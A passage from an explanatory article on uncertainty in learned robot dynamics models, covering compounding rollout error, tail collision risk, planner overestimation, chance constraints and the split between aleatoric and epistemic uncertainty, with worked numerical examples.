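# Uncertainty in sampled trajectories from learned dynamics models: is an accurate average prediction enough?

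## What does a learned dynamics model predict?

A learned dynamics model is a function, fitted to recorded data, that predicts the next state of a system from its current state and the action taken. Such models are most often used in robotics. An engineer who cannot write down the physics of a wheel on a wet floor can still record how the wheel moves and fit a neural network to the recordings. The robot's software can then try out actions in the model first, which costs less and causes less damage than trying them on the hardware. Most of the research is in model-based reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system uses such a model to help it learn which actions to choose. Researchers who work with video often call much the same thing a "world model".

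A learned dynamics model can predict the average outcome correctly even when the real system's outcomes vary widely around it. Whether that average is enough to act on depends first on which of several possible quantities is being averaged.

### States, actions and transitions

A small cart is rolling towards the edge of a table. Its state is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, here its distance to the edge and its speed. Its action is whatever the motor does during the next short interval, such as pushing or braking. A transition is a record of the state before one such interval, the action during it, and the state after. In one transition, the cart starts 50 cm from the edge, moving at 20 cm per second, and brakes lightly; a tenth of a second later it is 48.1 cm from the edge, moving at 18 cm per second.

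The training set is a long list of these transitions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) uses simulated systems ranging from a cart balancing a pole (four numbers for the state, one for the action) to a running robot called the half-cheetah (seventeen and six). Its networks output the change in the state, which the software adds to the current state. A cart hardly moves in a tenth of a second, so the current state is already a decent guess at the next one, and the network only has to learn the difference.

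The list of numbers has to be long enough to predict from. If the cart's log held distances but no speeds, identical entries could be followed by very different futures, and no function of the entry could predict them all. In *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, Wang, Cai and Hong (2026) measured this effect by giving a network one coordinate of a point moving round a circle. Sixteen steps ahead, the error was 0.778 when the network had only the current coordinate and 0.056 when it had the last eight values. The motion was the same in both cases, so most of the apparent unpredictability came from missing information.

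### One next state, or a distribution over next states

A deterministic model outputs a single next state, while a probabilistic model outputs a probability distribution over possible next states.

Engineers usually train deterministic models to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and recorded next state, averaged over the training set. Suppose the table has an oily film that the cart's sensors don't detect. When the cart brakes from a certain speed, half the time the wheels grip and it stops after 4 cm, and half the time it slides for 16 cm. If the whole braking manoeuvre counts as one step, predicting 4 cm gives an average squared error of (0² + 12²)/2 = 72. Predicting 10 cm gives (6² + 6²)/2 = 36, the lowest possible average. Training therefore pushes the network towards predicting 10 cm, a distance at which the cart never stops.

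*Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (Porcher, Carion et al., 2026) derives the same result for two equally likely futures. Switching to absolute error does not fix the problem, because every prediction between the two outcomes then scores equally well. The paper also describes current models that predict in the feature space of pretrained vision networks as still largely deterministic.

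The general statement is short. Write s for the state, a for the action, s′ for the next state and f for the model, and let f\*(s, a) be the conditional mean, the average next state given this state and this action. Then

E‖f(s, a) − s′‖² = E‖f\*(s, a) − s′‖² + E‖f(s, a) − f\*(s, a)‖²

where E stands for the average over the data. The first term on the right does not contain f, so training can do nothing about it. The second term is zero exactly when f equals the conditional mean. A perfectly trained network therefore returns the mean and carries no information about the scatter around it. The leftover training error does reveal how large the scatter is on average, but as a single number for the entire data set. It cannot tell an engineer that the cart is erratic near the oil and reliable elsewhere.

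A probabilistic model needs a different training loss. In the common design the network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each number in the state, which together define a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). For one number the loss is, up to constants,

(μ − s′)²/σ² + log σ²

The first term penalises misses, less heavily where the stated variance is large. The second charges for stating a large variance. The two balance when σ² equals the average squared miss for that state and action. For the braking cart that is 36, so the model outputs a stopping distance of 10 cm with a standard deviation of 6 cm. (This spread has two sources, randomness in the system and ignorance of it, which call for different treatment.)

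A bell curve centred on 10 is a better prediction than 10 alone, but its shape is still wrong because it is highest exactly where the cart never stops. *MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a robot that may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. The average route runs through the obstacle, and widening a single bell curve only puts more probability between the two real routes. Huang instead uses a weighted mixture of several bell curves, one for each distinct future.

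### Rollouts and how their errors grow

A single predicted step is rarely enough to base a decision on, so the software feeds the predicted state back into the model with the next action to predict another state, and repeats. The resulting trajectory is called a rollout, and the number of steps is its horizon. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, report that most work of this kind on robot control used horizons of 20 to 30 steps. For the cart, that is two or three seconds.

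From the second step on, the model takes its own previous prediction as input, including any error in it. How much the error grows depends on whether the system stretches or shrinks small differences between states. If each step multiplies a small gap between two states by at most L, and each single prediction is off by at most ε, then the error after H steps is at most ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)). For L above 1, this bound grows exponentially with H, which is the rate the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for this problem. With one-step errors of at most 1 mm, the bound at 20 steps is about 19 cm if L = 1.2, while if L = 0.9 it never exceeds 1 cm.

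Experiments are consistent with the arithmetic. Lambert and colleagues trained networks on simulated linear systems whose stability they could set. For stable systems, the error rose for a while and then levelled off. Near the limit of stability, accuracy fell quickly, and beyond it the error became too large to plot. They add that by the time the error levels off, the predictions are usually useless for control.

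Prediction error still grows with the horizon when the model is nearly exact. Wang and colleagues fitted a single coefficient to data from the rule x′ = 0.9x + noise, with noise of variance 1, and recovered 0.9001. The mean squared error was still 0.998 at one step and 5.10 at sixteen. Each step adds new noise while part of the old noise carries over, so the expected squared error is the sum 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 and so on, with one term per step. The rollout's average is correct here at every horizon, but the real trajectories spread out around it. A training curve does not show this growth because one-step training gives the model the true state at every step, so its error stays at 0.998.

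When the dynamics are nonlinear, a model that predicts the one-step mean exactly can still get the mean wrong at later steps. Wang and colleagues give a minimal example, z′ = z² + noise, where the noise has mean 0 and variance 1. The exact one-step mean is z², so applying it twice from z = 0 predicts 0. But after one step the real system is at a random value whose square averages 1, so the true mean after two steps is 1.

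### Carrying forward the mean, or many samples

The fix in this case is to pass a random sample from the model's distribution to the next step, instead of the mean. The software draws a new sample at each step and simulates many trajectories from the same starting point. In the squared example, the sampled states scatter after one step, their squares average about 1, and the two-step mean comes out right. The trajectories also show how wide the range of outcomes is and whether the outcomes split into groups. There are several ways to draw the samples, and they can give different widths.

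Sampled rollouts are only as accurate as the distribution they are drawn from. Suppose a model of the squared system predicts the one-step mean exactly but has a noise variance of 4. Its sampled rollouts from 0 then average 4 after two steps instead of the correct 1, because squaring turns the error in the first step's variance into an error in the second step's mean.

The practical benefit of sampling is less settled than these examples suggest. On four simulated tasks, Chua and colleagues compared carrying 20 sampled states forward per action sequence with carrying forward only the mean. The type of model mattered most, and a single deterministic network did worst. Sampling instead of using only the mean made a comparatively minor difference, although rollouts without any spread did poorly on the half-cheetah when the horizon was long. However, they measured reward on benchmark tasks, not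 rare accidents, so a method that mostly changes the tails of the predicted distribution would not be expected to show a large benefit.

### What rollouts are for

One main use of a learned dynamics model is planning. In model predictive control, the planner proposes many action sequences, rolls each one out in the model, adds up the predicted rewards (scores for being in good states and taking good actions), and picks the sequence with the highest total. It then executes only the first action, measures the system's actual state, and plans again. In one comparison on the half-cheetah, Chua and colleagues had the planner try five rounds of 500 candidate sequences for each decision, with each round after the first concentrated around the best sequences from the previous round.

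Replanning helps a great deal because each measurement removes the accumulated prediction error, but it does not help with irreversible actions. If the model predicts too short a stopping distance, the planner will brake too late, and the measurement that reveals the error may arrive when the cart no longer has room to stop before the end of the table.

The other main use is to train a policy, a function that maps each state directly to an action. Rollouts serve as synthetic experience, so the policy needs far less time on the real machine. Researchers call such methods Dyna-style, after an architecture that Richard Sutton published in 1991. One of them, MBPO (2019), uses only short rollouts to keep errors from accumulating, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a small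 one-wheeled robot, the Mini Wheelbot, whose policy outperformed a conventional predictive controller at racing after 11 minutes of real driving. That system cut rollouts short wherever the model was too uncertain.

Both uses search for actions that score well in the model, so they also find actions that the model's errors make look better than they are. Frauenknecht and colleagues call this model exploitation, where the predicted return (the sum of rewards along a trajectory) is higher than the return from the real system.

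### Three meanings of "mean-accurate"

A learned dynamics model can be right on average in three senses. It is mean-accurate for one step if its predicted next state equals the average next state. It is mean-accurate for the trajectory if the state it predicts at the end of a rollout equals the average state the real system reaches under the same actions. It is mean-accurate for the return if the total reward it predicts equals the average total reward.

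None of these guarantees another. In the squared system, the one-step mean is exact but the two-step mean is wrong. A model can also get individual steps wrong and still predict the correct mean after several steps if its errors cancel. This happens if it overestimates how far the cart travels while speeding up and underestimates the distance by the same amount while the cart brakes.

The return computed from an average state can be wrong even when that average is exact. If the cart on the oily table starts braking 12 cm from the edge, half the time it stops 8 cm short of the edge, and half the time it falls off, with a nominal stopping point 4 cm beyond the edge. The model correctly predicts the average, 2 cm short of the edge. If a fall costs 100 and anything else costs nothing, the cost at that average position is 0, but the average cost is 50. As Huang states, the cost of the expected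 future is generally not the expected cost. A return can also be right when the predicted states are wrong. A model that misplaces the cart by 10 cm in the middle of a large table still predicts the correct cost, because the cart is too far from the edge to fall.

*Planning with Expectation Models* (Wan, Abbas and colleagues, 2019) proves that planning with the average next state loses nothing if the value function, the expected future return from a state, is linear in the numbers that describe the state. The designer chooses those numbers, which makes this condition less restrictive. For example, the cart's state could include an entry that is 1 if the cart has fallen and 0 if it has not. The average of that entry is the probability of a fall, here 0.5, and multiplying it by 100 gives the correct expected cost. If the state contains only distance and speed, their averages don't show that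 the cart might fall.

Ordinary training fits only the one-step mean, but the planner ranks actions by return, so a model with a smaller prediction error does not necessarily lead to better decisions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists this mismatch first among the limitations of model-based methods.

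## Why can a model with the right average still be unsafe?

A robot's average position over many runs can be well clear of a wall even though a sizeable share of those runs hit it. Several mechanisms cause this, and removing one leaves the others in place.

### The same clearance with different spreads

Suppose a delivery robot is about to pass a wall, and its dynamics model correctly predicts an average clearance of 0.5 m. The real clearance follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 0.1 m, the wall is five standard deviations from the average, and the robot hits it about 3 times in 10 million passes. If the standard deviation is 0.5 m, the wall is one standard deviation away, and the robot hits it on about 16% of passes. A model that outputs only the mean predicts 0.5 m in both cases.

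| Standard deviation | Chance of collision at an average clearance of 0.5 m | Average clearance that keeps the chance at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.00003% | 0.23 m |
| 0.2 m | 0.6% | 0.47 m |
| 0.3 m | 4.8% | 0.70 m |
| 0.5 m | 16% | 1.16 m |

From the top row to the bottom, the spread grows by a factor of 5 and the risk by a factor of more than 500,000. The risk grows so much faster because collisions occur in the tail of the distribution, and the probability in the tail depends very strongly on the spread.

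### Two outcomes with a safe point between them

With a bell curve, the average is at least the most likely outcome. That isn't true if the robot is on the crown of an icy path, with a ditch 1 m to either side of the centre line, and always slides into one ditch or the other with equal probability. Its average final position is the centre line, which is safe, but it never ends up there.

Knowing the standard deviation, which is 1 m here, helps less than it did beside the wall. If the ditches run from 0.8 m to 1.2 m on each side, a bell curve of that width centred on the path gives about a 19% chance of landing in one. The true chance is 100%, so the predicted risk is too low by a factor of about five, even though the mean and variance are both correct. Chua and colleagues, whose networks output bell curves, call that choice reasonable, assuming the system's randomness has a single peak.

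The bell curve can also overstate risk. If the hazard were a post 0.4 m wide on the centre line instead of the ditches, the robot would slide past it every time, but the bell curve would predict a collision on 16% of runs. A planner using it might reject a safe path.

### Nonlinear dynamics and nonlinear costs

For a function f that curves, the average of f(s) generally differs from f applied to the average of s. When the spread is small, the difference is roughly half the curvature times the variance:

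E[f(s)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ f″(μ) σ²

Here μ is the average of s and σ² is its variance. If f is the dynamics, as in the rule z′ = z² + noise, the predicted average trajectory is wrong, and if f is the cost, the score is wrong.

A robot driving to a charging station is a more physical example than the squared rule. The robot turns to face the station, which is 10 m away across an empty floor, and then drives 10 m without correcting its course. The model predicts the average heading after the turn exactly, which is straight at the station, but real headings vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.3 radians (about 17°). A rollout that uses only the average heading ends at the station. The real robot travels 9.56 m forward on average, because a deviation to either side shortens the forward distance. Its final sideways position, which the rollout predicts to be zero, has a standard deviation of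 almost 3 m.

For costs, the standard example is the squared distance from a goal g:

E[(s − g)²] = (μ − g)² + σ²

Suppose one plan ends exactly at the goal on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and another ends 0.3 m short on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. If the planner scores each plan by the squared distance from its average end point to the goal, the scores are 0 and 0.09 m², and it picks the first plan. But the expected squared distance to the goal is 0.25 m² for the first plan and 0.10 m² for the second, so the second plan is better.

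One-step predictions are never exact in practice, and adding up rewards along a rollout magnifies their errors. Suppose the model is off by 1 mm at each step, always in the same direction, and earlier errors neither grow nor shrink. The position is off by 20 mm at step 20. A score that adds up the positions is off by 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 mm, whereas twenty separate one-step errors would total only 20 mm. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives a general bound in which the error in the return can grow with the square of the horizon.

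### Small risks over many steps

A standard deviation of 21.5 cm and an average clearance of 0.5 m give a collision risk of 1%. At ten steps per second, a 50-step trip takes five seconds. If the robot runs the 1% risk at each step, and the steps are independent, it completes the trip without a collision with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, so it collides on about 39% of trips.

Independence is a strong assumption. If a single cause, such as a slippery floor, produces all the failures, mostly the same runs fail at each step, and the probability of at least one failure can stay close to 1%. If no run fails at more than one step, that probability is 50%. Control engineers often plan with the higher figure because, by Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one failure never exceeds the sum of the separate probabilities, whatever the dependence between them.

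Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, use this inequality to divide an allowed total risk among the steps. Dividing 1% equally over 50 steps allows 0.02% per step. With a bell curve, the clearance needed per step then rises from 2.33 to 3.54 standard deviations, so reducing the risk fiftyfold takes only about 50% more clearance. The increase is this small because the bell curve has thin tails. Their method also optimises how the risk is divided, since a division fixed in advance often makes plans more cautious than necessary.

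*(Stochastic) Model Predictive Control* (2021), which works through a simulated example, warns that its safety condition limits the probability of a violation at each prediction step, not over an entire trajectory. A reader who mistakes the per-step limit for a limit on the whole trajectory could therefore underestimate the risk. The paper adds that the real system may violate the condition less often than the limit allows, because the planner keeps wider margins for steps further ahead.

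### Choosing the best-looking plan

A planner compares hundreds of plans, and choosing among them introduces another error. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the estimate of each plan's return has an independent error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates are right on average across the plans, but the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is the one whose return it overestimates most.

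If the errors are normally distributed, the largest and smallest of 100 draws differ by 5.015 standard deviations on average, according to *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026). By symmetry, the largest is on average half that distance above zero. The chosen plan therefore looks about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is, on average, even though the estimates as a whole are unbiased.

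*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect for decision analysis, where consultants estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high, because it was chosen for having the highest estimate, and its true value is no higher. So its overestimate, the estimate minus the true value, is at least as large as the truly best option's. The truly best option's overestimate averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the chosen option's overestimate averages zero or more.

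If all the plans are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the robot picks. The danger comes from acting on the inflated estimate. Suppose 100 routes all have a true clearance of 0.2 m, and each estimate is off by about 0.1 m. The chosen route will appear to have a clearance of about 0.45 m, so a robot programmed to drive only if the clearance exceeds 0.4 m will usually go.

When the plans differ in quality, the planner may also choose a worse one. For N candidates with independent errors of scale σ, *Search or Scoring?* (2026) bounds the average gap in quality between the best candidate and the chosen plan by 2σ√(2 log N), or about 6σ for 100 candidates. The paper approximates the overestimate by σ√(2 log N), or 3.0σ for 100 candidates, somewhat above the exact 2.5σ.

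The figure of 2.5 assumes equally good plans and independent errors, and real planning problems usually have neither. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, calculated that with three options the overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations when their true values are equal, 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. (The original paper gave 0.22 for the middle case because of a simulation error.) Errors that all plans share also reduce the effect. If a model overestimates the floor's grip in every plan, it raises all the estimates together without changing their ranking. Similar action sequences pass through similar states, so a planner's 100 candidates probably behave like a smaller number of independent ones.

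Learned models make the effect worse because their errors are larger where training data are sparse. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, but the clearance estimates have an error of 0.05 m for 50 of them and 0.25 m for the other 50. The plan that looks best will then almost always come from the second group. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, notes that this kind of model exploitation can lead to false predictions of complete safety as well as of large returns. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which the model is accurate and calibrated on past data, but the option it ranks highest lies where data were sparse and has no real benefit.

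A low average error on test data may not be reliable evidence of safety, because the test set contains ordinary states and actions, whereas the planner will execute an action that it found by searching for extreme predictions.

The experimental evidence for this comes partly from learned rewards, where the search exploits errors in the score instead of the dynamics. In *Goodhart in the Planner (2026)*, a planner searched for actions that scored well under a reward learned from preference labels. Searching harder lowered the true return on every task except opening a window. When the planner used the true reward instead, searching harder maintained or improved the return on every task but one, so most of the loss came from the learned score, not the search. The paper concludes that such a score can be checked only where the planner will optimise it.

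*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) concluded that it can be best to exploit a learned dynamics model only partially. Later planners often penalize uncertain predictions for the same reason.

### Expected cost and chance constraints

Planners that sample trajectories usually average the cost over the samples and pick the action sequence with the lowest average. The spread of the samples affects this choice only as far as the cost function accounts for it.

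Suppose the route past the wall takes 10 seconds and has a 16% chance of collision, while a detour takes 14 seconds and has almost none. If the planner minimizes average time over a million sampled trajectories for each route, and a collision doesn't change the time, it chooses the route past the wall even though about 160,000 of those samples hit it. Adding a 20-second penalty for a collision raises that route's average to 10 + 0.16 × 20 = 13.2 seconds, so the planner still chooses it. It takes the detour only if the penalty is more than 25 seconds.

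The planner of Chua and colleagues estimates the spread in outcomes from both random noise and the model's limited data, but then optimises only the expected cost. *Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) warns that this can lead to "very risky and unsafe behavior". Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues built a planner that adds a large cost whenever the predicted probability of violating a safety constraint exceeds a set limit, and tested it on tasks that included a windy bridge.

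A limit of this kind is a chance constraint, a requirement that the probability of entering a forbidden region C stay at or below a stated limit δ:

P(s ∈ C) ≤ δ

Barbosa and Löfberg combine the two ideas in the usual way, by having the planner minimise expected cost among the plans that satisfy the constraint. With δ = 1%, the planner rejects the route past the wall, whatever cost is assigned to a collision.

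For a bell curve and a single wall, the constraint is equivalent to requiring an average clearance of at least k standard deviations, where k depends only on δ and is 2.33 for 1%. The right-hand column of the table of clearances comes from this rule. At a limit of 50%, k is zero and the constraint depends only on the average, as *Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Initial State and Variance Interpolation* (2023) points out. A planner that checks only whether the average prediction is on the safe side of the wall is therefore using a chance constraint with a limit of 50%.

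A large enough penalty can produce the same choice as a chance constraint in any one situation. In the example, any penalty above 25 is enough, but if the detour took 30 seconds, the penalty would have to exceed 125. A designer who fixes one penalty for all situations therefore accepts more risk in some than in others. More generally, Younger points out that such a penalty trades safety against reward and does not guarantee a safe choice.

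Expected cost is a reasonable measure when a collision has a monetary price, such as the repair bill for a scratched bumper, because accepting more risk to save time then makes sense. A chance constraint with a 1% limit rules out a plan with a 1.1% risk however much time it would save, and it treats a scrape and a crash alike. The case for the constraint is strongest when the harm has no agreed price or the designer has to meet a stated safety standard.

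*Gaussian behaviors and stochastic data-driven control* (2026) mentions a compromise called conditional value at risk, which averages over the worst outcomes and so accounts for their severity. For a bell curve, it also sets how many standard deviations the predicted average must be from the wall. If the average over the worst 1% of outcomes must stay clear of the wall, that number is 2.67 instead of 2.33.

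Neither approach can correct a wrong distribution. On the icy path, a chance constraint calculated from a single bell curve would put the risk of failure at 19% for a plan that always fails. A planner that counts collisions among a few dozen samples will often find none when the true risk is 1%.

### When the average is enough

The optimal controller needs only the average prediction when the dynamics are linear and known, the noise is additive and independent from step to step, the cost is quadratic, and there are no constraints. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence, because the best controller acts as if the average prediction were certain to come true. *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty* (Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a fundamental theorem of linear control.

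The one-step case shows why it holds. Let the next state be s + u + w, where u is the action and w is noise with mean 0 and variance σ². The cost is the squared distance from the goal plus a charge r for large actions. Its expected value is

E[(s + u + w − g)² + r u²] = (s + u − g)² + r u² + σ²

The noise adds σ² to the cost for every action, so it cannot change which action is best. With more steps, the same argument applies at each step, working backwards from the last. The expected future cost is again a quadratic function of the state plus a constant, and the noise affects only the constant, so more noise raises the expected cost without changing the best controller.

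Something close to this holds for many nonlinear systems too. Messerer and colleagues analyse a controller that plans with the noise-free prediction and replans at every step. If the dynamics and costs are smooth and there are no constraints, its extra cost over the best possible controller grows with the fourth power of the noise level, for small noise. Halving the noise then cuts the extra cost to a sixteenth. This helps to explain why controllers that ignore uncertainty so often work well. It also fits Chua and colleagues' finding that sampling helped only slightly on tasks scored by reward rather than by accidents.

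Safety problems nearly always have constraints, so they don't meet the no-constraints condition. Suppose the goal is 0.2 m from a wall and the standard deviation is 0.2 m. A certainty-equivalent controller still aims at the goal and hits the wall 16% of the time. Messerer and colleagues simulated a system with a heavy cost for going below a lower bound. The fourth-power pattern held for small noise, but for the larger starting values it ended at a noise level of about 0.1, roughly when the bound began to affect the solution. They conclude that planning with uncertainty gives a significant advantage only when there are large disturbances or constraints.

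No learned model meets the condition that the dynamics are known. Let the next state be s + bu, where the motor strength b averages 1 but has variance v, and let the goal be 0. The expected squared distance from the goal is (s + u)² + v u², which is smallest at u = −s/(1 + v). If v is 0.25, the best action corrects only 80% of the error, whereas a controller that uses the average strength corrects all of it. Larger actions make the next state more uncertain, so a smaller correction is better even though the system is linear and the cost quadratic. *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (2023) says that planning with a learned model's mean estimate is in general susceptible to model bias and has been proven optimal only for linear systems.

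### How far replanning and margins help

Frequent replanning prevents much of the spread from building up, even with the same model and the same average prediction. Suppose random disturbances push the robot sideways by 0.1 m per step (one standard deviation), and its planned path is 0.5 m from a wall. If it executes 25 actions without measuring its position, the standard deviation of its position grows to 0.1 × √25 = 0.5 m, and the chance of being in the wall at the last step is 16%. If it measures its position and fully corrects its course at each step, the standard deviation stays at 0.1 m, and the total risk over the 25 steps is at most about 7 in a million.

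This protection depends on accurate, prompt measurements and on the robot still being able to correct its course when they arrive. If it can correct only every tenth step, the standard deviation reaches 0.32 m between corrections, and the risk just before each one is about 6%. Barbosa and Löfberg accept that replanning gives some robustness, but they consider planning that ignores uncertainty fundamentally inadequate for handling it systematically.

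Replanning also repeats the selection among plans at every step. In some of its experiments, *Goodhart in the Planner* found that the learned score of the executed episode fell as the planner searched harder. The paper interprets this as the planner repeatedly choosing plans that looked good when it made them but no longer did once it replanned.

Wide margins work without any measurement. A planner that keeps an average clearance of five standard deviations has almost no risk if the distribution is Gaussian. If the planner knows only the mean and variance, it can rely on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution but only limits the risk to 1/(1 + 5²), or 3.8%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes almost ten standard deviations, and a robot that keeps this far from everything may be unable to get through a door. Barbosa and Löfberg consider the inequality significantly too conservative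 when the disturbances are Gaussian.

Designers often set the safety margin as a fixed distance. Younger's planner keeps such a buffer from every hazard, and he notes that it enforces safety in the learned model, not in the environment. A fixed buffer protects the robot only while the real spread of its trajectories stays as small as the designer assumed. A clearance of 0.5 m is ample on a dry floor where the standard deviation is 0.1 m. If water on the floor raises the standard deviation to 0.5 m, the robot hits the wall on about one pass in six.

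## How does noise in the world differ from ignorance of it?

A dynamics model may predict a standard deviation of 0.5 m in a robot's position beside a wall for two different reasons. The floor may be wet in patches, so that the robot's path really does vary that much from run to run. Or the robot may never have driven on this floor, and its training data fit both a path well clear of the wall and one that ends in it. The predicted chance of a collision can be 16% in either case. A few test drives would shrink the spread on the unfamiliar floor but confirm it on the wet one.

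### Two sources of spread

Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread that comes from randomness in the system. For example, a gust pushes a drone off course, or a box slips in a gripper at a slightly different moment on each attempt. Sensor noise has the same effect on a model that learns from sensor readings, because the recorded next state varies even when the true one doesn't.

Epistemic uncertainty is the spread that comes from not knowing the dynamics. It is usually large in states the robot has never visited. It is still substantial after a few visits, because many functions fit a few transitions.

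*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) quotes the example of a weather forecaster. She can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, which is aleatoric uncertainty, or she can estimate it at 20% from so little data that the estimate itself is in doubt, which is epistemic uncertainty.

### What unlimited data would leave

A practical test is to imagine unlimited further data of the same kind, meaning more transitions from the same sensors in the same conditions, and to ask how much spread would remain. Suppose the robot brakes from the same speed n times, and its stopping distance varies with a standard deviation of σ. The engineer knows σ but has only these runs from which to estimate the average. The variance of the prediction for the next run is then

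σ² + σ²/n

With σ = 0.3 m, the second term, which is the epistemic part, is 0.0225 m² after 4 runs and 0.0009 m² after 100, and it goes to zero as runs are added. The first term stays at 0.09 m² no matter how many runs the engineer does.

The test only works if the data cover the states in which the robot will act. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a problem with two regions. All the training data come from the first, where every outcome is a fair coin flip. In the second, the outcome is always the same, but the training data don't indicate what it is. No amount of data from the first region reduces this uncertainty, but a single observation from the second removes it.

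A robot that has driven only on dry floors and is about to cross ice is in a similar position. More dry-floor data may never show whether it can stop on ice, so someone applying the test carelessly would class this uncertainty as noise, although one or two runs on ice might resolve it. Young therefore separates uncertainty that more data from the same source would remove from uncertainty that only a different source would remove.

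A little ice in the training data is enough in principle, but Young's bounds show that n samples achieve almost nothing unless the missing region makes up at least about 1/n of them. If ice occurs in one transition out of 100,000, a robot's 1,000 recorded transitions almost certainly include no ice.

### Splitting the variance

Let y be the outcome, such as the clearance from a wall, and let W be the parameters of the model (for a neural network, its weights). Limited data leave many settings of W plausible, so W gets a probability distribution of its own. Each setting predicts an average outcome, E[y|W], and a noise variance, Var[y|W]. Any deviation from the overall average then has two parts:

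y − E[y] = (y − E[y|W]) + (E[y|W] − E[y])

Squaring this and averaging gives the average square of each bracket, plus twice the average of their product. For any fixed W, the first bracket averages zero and the second is a constant, so the product averages zero and drops out. The result is the law of total variance:

Var(y) = Var_W(E[y|W]) + E_W(Var[y|W])

The term Var_W(E[y|W]) measures epistemic uncertainty. It is the variance of the predicted averages across the plausible parameter settings, so it is zero if every setting predicts the same average. The term E_W(Var[y|W]) measures aleatoric uncertainty, and is the noise variance that each setting predicts, averaged over the settings.

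Suppose two settings are equally plausible. One predicts an average clearance of 0.7 m and the other 0.3 m, and both predict noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. Each average lies 0.2 m from their mean of 0.5 m, so the epistemic variance is 0.04 m². The aleatoric variance is 0.09 m². The total variance is 0.13 m², which gives a standard deviation of 0.36 m.

The variance split can miss ignorance about the noise itself. Suppose instead that both settings predict an average of 0.5 m, but one predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 m and the other 0.5 m. The total variance is again 0.13 m², but this time the formula assigns all of it to aleatoric uncertainty because the averages agree. Yet the engineer doesn't know whether the risk of a collision is 3 in 10 million or 16%, and more passes would show which is right. Structural engineers have the same problem with wind. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues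 (2026) point out in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that the wind on a building is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from historical records, so their model of the randomness also reflects incomplete knowledge.

### Splitting the entropy

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is from all of its probabilities, so it also registers disagreement about the size or shape of the noise. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. With logarithms to base 2, a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. (For a continuous outcome such as a position, an integral replaces the sum.) The corresponding split is

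H(y) = I(y; W) + E_W(H[y|W])

H(y) is the entropy of the prediction after averaging the probabilities over all plausible parameter settings. E_W(H[y|W]) is the aleatoric part, the entropy that would remain, on average, if we knew the correct setting. The difference, I(y; W), is the epistemic part, the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters.

Suppose two equally plausible settings each predict whether a wheel will slip. The overall chance of slipping is 50% in every row of this table.

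| Chance of slipping, setting A | Chance of slipping, setting B | Total entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0% | 100% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

Mutual information is symmetric, so the same number also measures how much an observation of y would teach about W:

H(y) − E_W(H[y|W]) = H(W) − E_y(H[W|y])

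The right-hand side is the expected drop in uncertainty about the parameters once the outcome is known. In the top row, trying the manoeuvre gives no information about which setting is correct, whereas in the bottom row one attempt identifies it. An engineer can therefore use the epistemic part to decide which states and actions to try next.

### Choosing which states to try

In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2018), Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues appear to have been the first to state both splits in full for neural dynamics models with complicated noise. They credit earlier splits to Kendall and Gal, for computer vision, and to McAllister, for control with Gaussian processes, a different type of model.

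Their network represents ignorance with random weights. It represents randomness in the system with an extra random input, which takes a new value for every transition, and some noise added to the output. To estimate the epistemic uncertainty (the part due to ignorance) for a given state, they drew 500 settings of the weights and 500 values of the random input. They then estimated the entropy of the pooled predictions and subtracted the average entropy of the predictions from a single setting of the weights.

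They first tried this on a toy problem in which the noise depends on the input:

y = 7 sin(x) + 3|cos(x/2)| ε

Here ε is noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The 750 training inputs lay in three clumps around −4, 0 and 4, with few points in between. The noise is strongest at x = 0, in the middle of a clump, where more data would help least. The epistemic part of the uncertainty was correctly high in the gaps and low in the clumps, but total uncertainty did not show where the gaps were.

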